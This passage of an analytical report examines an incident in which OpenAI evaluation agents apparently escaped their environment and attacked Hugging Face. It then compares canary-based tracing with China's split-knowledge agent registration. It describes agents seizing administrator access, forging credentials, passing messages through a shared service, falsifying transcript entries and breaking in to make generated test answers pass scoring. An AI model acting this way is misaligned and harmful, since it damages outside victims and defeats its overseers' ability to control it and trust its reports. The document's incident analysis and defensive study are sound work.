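| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked unusual network activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of a shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its evaluations |
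| 13 July | Hugging Face knew it had an intruder, but not whose agents were responsible | It locked the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack | It disclosed the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew only what Hugging Face had announced | It asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI back to ExploitGym | It began stopping the runs |
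| 20 July | The companies found that their evidence matched | OpenAI blocked the evaluation completely |
| 21 July | Both companies knew the source | OpenAI announced its responsibility |

### OpenAI had identified the source two weeks earlier

The shared service was Artifactory, which supplied the agents with software packages. When responders investigated the alert on 27 June, they traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board. An inventory is supposed to make this kind of identification possible. OpenAI had managed it 14 days before the break-in, but the run continued.

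OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call staff's advice. Agents in ExploitGym are assigned to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like their normal work. If so, knowing the source could have made the alert seem less serious.

The agents had already made themselves administrators of Artifactory on 26 June, and they kept that control until their activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI responded much more strongly this time, taking Artifactory offline, revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the route they had used. It resumed its evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

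Stopping the run on 27 June might therefore not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since a new run could have found another way out. The decision to resume mattered at least as much. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand the significance of the message board. A record of the evaluation that included the May and June observations might have helped them, but only if they had read it before approving the restart.

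OpenAI is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt evaluations by agent type, workload or task.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well the monitoring would work in future incidents, because the company improved it with hindsight about this one. The alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

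OpenAI's timeline for 19 July is a rare record of how long a real response took. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took over an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Faster identification might have saved some of that time, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay went on tracing the activity and how much on deciding what to do.

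### Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a response that didn't depend on identifying the attacker. The company closed the flaws, removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attacker's logs, so it knew a lot about what the agents had done.

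It still didn't know that most of the agents ran on a research model inside OpenAI that the public had never been able to use. It suggested that they used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

The intrusion supports the argument for restricting access first, because Hugging Face could revoke a stolen credential without knowing who held it. But it did need to know which of its own credentials and machines the agents had reached. An inventory of its systems would have helped with that, and it did not need a list of OpenAI's agents.

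Hugging Face may also deserve only part of the credit for ending the attack. METR found that many of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all 11 that it identified as the most important coordinators. It suspects that an outside process killed them, but doesn't know which one. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The lockout did have an effect, because those agents then found that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

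The agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The known damage to customers was still limited. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed five datasets of customer content.

Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't shut the agents down at their source, and OpenAI didn't yet know that it needed to. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

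### How the two investigations met

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

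None of these clues was an identity for an agent. The credentials gave access to Hugging Face, and the storage account belonged to someone whose login had leaked. Only the hostname pointed to OpenAI, and on its own it could have meant that an outsider had hijacked OpenAI's server. The clues were convincing because both companies had found the same combination.

OpenAI discovered the connection partly by luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned of it when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that no longer worked. Hugging Face had no established system for looking up who operated the agents, though researchers have proposed one.

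By then, a week had passed since Hugging Face locked the agents out, but identifying the source was still useful. OpenAI could block ExploitGym, cut the research environment's internet access, lock away the model and look for other victims. In its initial announcement, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the attack, and that it would notify the services. Some of the account holders might otherwise never have known about this use.

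Identification also affects who faces legal or political consequences. Schneier asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If Hugging Face had publicly guessed at a culprit on 16 July and been wrong, the mistake could have done considerable harm.

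### What separate identities and complete lists could have changed

OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential. The agents used it to build their first message board, without needing to exploit a flaw. With separate credentials, responders could have told the runs apart and cut off just one.

Separate credentials alone wouldn't have prevented the messages, because two agents with their own logins can still communicate if the service lets each read what the other writes. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July agents created another message board using requests that needed no login. So the service also had to refuse anonymous requests and keep the runs apart. Even these measures would have been fragile once agents could forge administrator credentials, as they did on 13 July, because the logs might then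 have shown an invented identity.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Agents had created the first two administrator accounts on 26 June, and responders discovered the takeover on 5 July only because Artifactory had crashed. A daily comparison of live accounts with an approved list, similar to the check on agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, might have caught those two accounts about eight days earlier, provided the agents couldn't edit the list.

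The shutdown provides the best evidence that an organisation needs a complete list of what it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that they had shut down every workload using this family of research models. On 29 July they found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from a particular point in its training. OpenAI says it had little traffic and doesn't report that it did any harm. But the teams had overlooked it, so their report of a complete shutdown was wrong for six days.

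An inventory of agents would have helped only if it recorded each agent's model version. Limits on access could have helped even without an inventory. On 20 July, OpenAI initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the affected research environment. If the missed checkpoint was running there, the block applied to it before anyone knew it existed.

A complete list of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been enough, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down every earlier agent would not have removed the key, so the company also had to find and replace what those agents had stolen or left behind.

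### Tracing one action among 1,200 agents

Identifying the evaluation was much easier than identifying the agent behind a particular action. The agents chose their own names on the message board, and at least one accidentally posted under another's name. Some later began signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

METR could nevertheless match almost any message to the agent that wrote it, because OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR sampled 100 messages and searched for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in these transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

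This is good evidence that detailed records can make action attribution possible afterwards, but the investigation was slow and expensive. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and say those agents were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had falsified, though METR found only small tests of such falsification.

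Even an accurate match doesn't fully explain why an agent acted. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The OpenAI employees who launched the evaluation were the nearest people these actions could be traced to, but they hadn't requested the actions. This is the same problem as Dara's saved instruction, but on a much larger scale and with agents giving the instructions.

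As with the invoice agent's sub-agents, giving each of these agents its own owner makes little sense. Making one person accountable for each evaluation run would be more practical, as long as that person could stop every agent in it.

### Where the accounts differ or changed

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also said in the first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the later report shows that connecting the activity to Hugging Face depended on information from both companies.

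Hugging Face corrected its account too. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face "quietly" added a clarification about Modal, a cloud company whose service the agents had used. The agents had broken into an application run by one of Modal's customers, not Modal itself. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that the same edit softened a claim that the agents had obtained answer keys. Dubach argues that corrections are healthy if companies date them and make them openly.

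In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get test solutions. METR later found that the agents already had a way to generate the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate.

Some dates don't quite match. Willison, working from a talk OpenAI gave in August, lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. The report's introduction dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its list of events shows responders stopping runs on the evening of 19 July.

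OpenAI also gave two different accounts of its missed warnings on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying summary says they "should have". "Should have" is easier to defend, given what responders had found on 27 June.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's response from the investigation, so METR didn't check what OpenAI's staff knew or why they let the run continue. Only OpenAI has given an account of that decision, though it had little reason to invent a detail that reflects so badly on it.

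## Tracing an agent that belongs to someone else

An inventory lists only an organisation's own agents. Suppose a stranger's agent emails Ana's company, posing as a supplier and asking Ben to pay the supplier's invoices into a new bank account. No scan of the company's systems will find that agent, and the company could at most use its registry to refuse the agent access. To stop the agent from trying this elsewhere, someone has to find out who runs it.

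### Why neither side can trace the agent alone

Ana's company has the emails and the sender's address, but these don't show which model the agent uses or who pays for it. The model's vendor can log the text of each request, the time and the customer's account, but to the vendor this looks like one business conversation among thousands. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of this gap.

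The usual clues to identity are also weaker for agents, according to *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper from a US think tank. Online services mostly identify users by their accounts, devices and internet addresses. An agent can log in once and then take thousands of actions across several services, sometimes for more than one person, while writing much as a human would.

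Investigators can still trace payments and obtain court orders, as they do with human fraudsters. *Who Owns This Agent?* accepts that this works for individual cases, but argues that agents will cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them. This seems plausible, though the evidence is indirect. It includes a 263% rise in reported software flaws between 2020 and 2025, which is a poor guide to how many harmful agents nobody can trace.

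Watermarks, hidden patterns that some models leave in their text, can at best show which model wrote an email, not which customer was using it. Only the vendor can connect a conversation with an account, so the vendor needs something distinctive to search for.

### How the canary protocol works

The paper's solution is to put that distinctive content where the agent will read it. Security researchers call such a planted marker a canary. The protocol needs an authority that vendors recognise, such as a police force or the team that handles abuse at an email provider. In the case of the fake supplier, it would work like this:

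1. An investigator adds a made-up case number, "QX-58213-LM", to Ben's next reply.
2. The investigator notes when the agent receives the reply, say 14:02, and allows a few minutes either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. The authority sends the case number and the time window to every participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the text that its models received during that window.
5. A vendor that finds the case number looks up the account behind that session (one conversation or one run of an agent). It can warn the customer, suspend the account or, with the proper legal process, give the authority the customer's details.

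Getting a marker to the agent is easy when it accepts messages. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. For example, if the agent is working through a company's servers in order, the authority could leave a marked file on the next server and set an alert for when something opens it. A wrong guess wastes time but doesn't implicate anyone, because the agent never reads the marker.

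The paper's definition of a canary also includes any passage the agent has read that is long enough to be unique within the window. In principle, investigators could therefore trace an agent after it has gone. Many web servers attach a unique number to each response, and a vendor could search for that number if it still had the logs.

### Exact strings and combinations of meanings

A case number is a lexical canary, which the vendor finds by searching for the exact characters. The search is precise and takes little compute, but ordinary processing can change or remove the number. A telephone agent may get it wrong when converting speech to text. Other agents summarise web pages before reading them, or shorten old messages to save space.

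A semantic canary is instead a feature of the content, such as its style, subject or structure. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise that feature. For conversations, the researchers used 30 writing habits, such as citing authorities, giving oddly precise figures and raising an objection before making a point. These habits often survive summarising or rewording.

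A single habit, such as citing authorities, doesn't identify anyone, because many people share it. The authority therefore picks *k* features at random from the list, works all of them into its messages and tells the vendor which ones it picked. The vendor reports any session in which it detects at least *m* of them. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, the vendor can miss two features and still find the right session.

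The choice of *m* involves a trade-off. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 ordinary sessions in the window, and its classifier detects each of the five features in 10% of them. Suppose it also detects each feature in the right session with a probability of 90%, and that all these detections are independent. The chance that an ordinary session matches is then

P(match) = Σ (from *i* = *m* to 5) C(5, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(5−*i*),

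where C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* features from five. Replacing 0.1 with 0.9 and 0.9 with 0.1 gives the chance of finding the right session.

| Features required | Chance of finding the right session | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 86 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 4.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.1 |

Real features are correlated. Someone who cites authorities probably also likes precise figures, so false matches will be more common than the formula suggests. One of the paper's tests allows a rough check. Its classifier detected an average of 6.3 of 28 features (22.5%) in an ordinary session. If the features were independent, a rule requiring four out of five features would wrongly match about 1% of ordinary sessions. The measured rate was 3.6%, although this was based on only 150 such sessions.

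### What the tests found

The researchers tested three kinds of agent. For communication agents, they generated 200,000 artificial conversations of 12 messages each and used about 180,000 as unmarked examples. For web agents, they added canaries to pages from a sample of 10,000 and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For cyber agents, they had a working agent attempt 15 hacking exercises on isolated test websites.

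The search for exact strings recovered every reference code from the conversations and every random identifier that the researchers had planted in the exercises' server responses. Web pages were harder because software often strips out parts of a page before an agent reads it. When a model extracted the content, the best eight of 30 marker types each survived more than 60% of the time.

With five semantic features, the results were:

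| Kind of agent | Features required | Marked examples found | Unmarked examples wrongly matched | False matches per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

The detection rates are impressive, but the last column matters more to anyone who might be wrongly suspected. If 10,000 conversations were active during the window, the vendor would probably flag the fake supplier's session along with 150 innocent ones. The paper fairly describes the output as a ranked list for people to review, but a list that long can only start an investigation. It doesn't establish which session was the fake supplier's.

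Stricter rules shorten the list but miss more agents. Requiring six of nine features in conversations cut false matches to 0.20% but found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. For web pages, requiring six of seven features gave a false-match rate of 0.23% and found 76.7% of the marked pages.

An investigator could also repeat the test with a new random set of features and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the two rounds were independent, the first rule for conversations would leave about two false matches per 10,000 and still find 93% of the agents. In practice, someone whose writing naturally has many of the features might match twice, and the agent might not write back.

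The cyber result is the least certain. It appears to come from 28 marked sessions. The search found 27 of them, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed. In both the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to detect.

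Operators who resist tracing can lower the detection rates, substantially in some settings, but this tends to make their agents work less well.

### What could stop it from working

The protocol can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own computers, because no vendor has a log of what the agent read. The paper excludes these agents from its scope. It argues that even criminals often prefer vendors' models because those models are the most capable, and cites several cases. That preference may weaken as freely downloadable models improve.

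Vendors also have to cooperate by keeping the text of requests long enough to search it, building the classifiers and responding to authorities. The researchers didn't try the protocol on a real vendor's logs. Their speed test covered only exact strings and searched up to 13,000 documents, with search time growing in proportion to the number of documents.

The authority usually won't know which vendor to ask, so it has to ask all of them. This does little harm with exact strings, but with semantic canaries, every match at a vendor that doesn't host the agent is false. Searching five vendors with 10,000 conversations each would match about 750 innocent sessions under the first rule for conversations.

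Finding the right account may not end the search. If an outsider traced Ana's invoice agent to an account with the model vendor, that account would probably belong to the company behind the no-code builder. That company would then have to search its own records to find Ana's employer. If hidden text in an invoice had taken control of the agent, the trace would lead to the employer rather than the fraudster.

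Tang and Saadé point out that nobody has agreed how much evidence should justify action when attribution is only probable. The amount should depend on the action. A match on four features might be enough for a vendor to look more closely at an account, but it would be a poor reason to suspend a business's account or send police to someone's home.

Authorities could abuse these requests, because a vendor can't tell from a phrase and a time window whether the authority planted the phrase. A dishonest official could submit a sentence from a leaked document and learn who had asked a model about it. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes that vendors accept requests only from authenticated authorities with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests, log them for audit and review each one before acting. The vendor would run the search itself, so the authority wouldn't see unrelated conversations.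 Vendors could add a stronger safeguard by requiring the authority to register each canary with a court or an auditor before planting it.

### Registering agents in advance

A country could avoid much of this searching by having owners register their agents before anything goes wrong. In June 2026, China announced a national standard for connecting agents. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported that the standard was meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses would adopt agents. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, reported that in July the organisers of a Beijing conference issued more than 2,000 traceable identity codes to agents in key industries.

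It is unclear whether those codes belong to the system that *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described the same month. That system is meant to make agents traceable without telling businesses who owns the agents they deal with. He, Shan and colleagues call the method split-knowledge binding, because two government agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and its owner.

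Suppose Ben, in his spare time, runs an agent that sells second-hand furniture. Under this system he would register it as follows:

1. Ben proves his identity once, with a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center, a separate public institution, a reference number for him but not his name.
2. Ben installs the Center's connector alongside his agent and registers the agent's public key, a code that others can use to check its digital signatures. The Center issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person.
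3. When the agent contacts a marketplace that requires registration, it presents a fresh proof based on that credential. The marketplace checks the proof and keeps a record of it.

If the agent takes a buyer's money and sends nothing, the buyer can't find out who owns it and has to go to the authorities. A legal authority first compels the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then the Ministry to say whose number it is.

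| Party | Knows which agent it is | Knows it is Ben's |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Yes | No |
| State Information Center | Yes, with Ben's reference number | No |
| Ministry of Public Security | No, only the reference number | No, but knows the number is Ben's |
| Legal authority after both steps | Yes | Yes |

For a company's agent, the identity check uses China's register of organisations instead, so a trace would lead to Ana's employer. The employer would still need its own inventory to find Carla.

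He and colleagues argue that a victim can get a legal remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a specific legal person. Monitoring an anonymous agent doesn't identify anyone to sue, a bad reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and preventive controls sometimes fail. This is a good argument for having some way to trace agents, but the trace may lead to the wrong person. Criminals could pay people to register agents for them, as they have with other real-name systems. The risk is greater here because someone who has passed the identity check once can register any number of agents.

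Insiders wrote the paper. One contributor runs a company that helped build the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it, and the others are affiliated with government institutions involved in it. They published before the public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they report no performance figures. But they are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses, especially those that affect owners' privacy.

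### What owners give up

The design does protect Ben from businesses. The marketplace can't sell or leak his name because it never has it. A thief would have to steal both the Center's database of agents and the Ministry's record of names to match one to the other.

The protection from businesses is incomplete. The agent's public identifier is the same everywhere, so services could combine their records of what it has done. If it arranges collections from Ben's address, they can work out whose it is without the register.

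Ben has much less protection from the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, and no technical barrier stops an authority from improperly compelling both of them. The system does not notify Ben when someone identifies him. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace, because that would reveal the link the system is designed to hide. The Center can also see that several agents belong to the same unnamed person. It can block that person's agents if an authorised agency formally requests it, and the paper leaves open how the person could appeal.

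A different design could use cryptography to prevent anyone from recovering a name unless, say, three of five independent bodies took part. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better. They chose the two-agency split because the Ministry's service already worked that way, and they note that the state would probably appoint all five bodies anyway.

They suggest that a country should ask whether owners have more to fear from businesses or from the state. Their system suits a country where businesses are the greater threat and courts can restrain the authorities, and they advise against using it where courts can't. They decline to say which description fits China, saying that this needs a separate legal analysis. This gap is important because the case for the system depends on the answer.

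### How the two approaches compare

| | Canary search | Registration with split knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What owners disclose in advance | Nothing beyond their vendor account | Their identity, to the state |
| Whose data a trace involves | Everyone using the vendor's models during the window | The owner of the named agent |
| Agents it can trace | Those using a cooperating vendor's model | Registered ones, including those that run their own model |
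| What it needs from the incident | Distinctive text that the agent read | A proof or signature from the agent |
| Steps to a name | A search by each vendor, then a review | Two legal orders |

The canary search protects privacy better for the great majority of owners, whom nobody will ever need to trace. They don't have to register, and a vendor searches their sessions only if they were active during the period being searched. For an owner under investigation, registration is more precise because it identifies one registered person, whereas a semantic search could put 150 innocent sessions under suspicion.

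Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary under present law, so the system covers few harmful agents unless many services refuse unregistered ones. It also works only within China, because other countries have no agreement to recognise its identities. A canary search can trace an unregistered agent in any country where the vendor will cooperate.

Neither paper measures how long a complete trace takes. A vendor could search for an exact string quickly, but an authority first has to place the string where the agent will read it, and people have to review the result. If the agent is registered, its identifier is already in the marketplace's records. Once the Center revokes the credential, services that check it will reject the agent's next call, even if nobody knows Ben's name yet. Learning his name could take much longer, because it requires two legal orders.

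Registration would help with the agent emailing Ben about a new bank account only if email providers rejected messages from unregistered agents, and they would first have to distinguish agents' messages from people's. A canary in Ben's reply seems the better choice. Registration is more useful to a bank, which can demand proof of it before letting any outside software move money.
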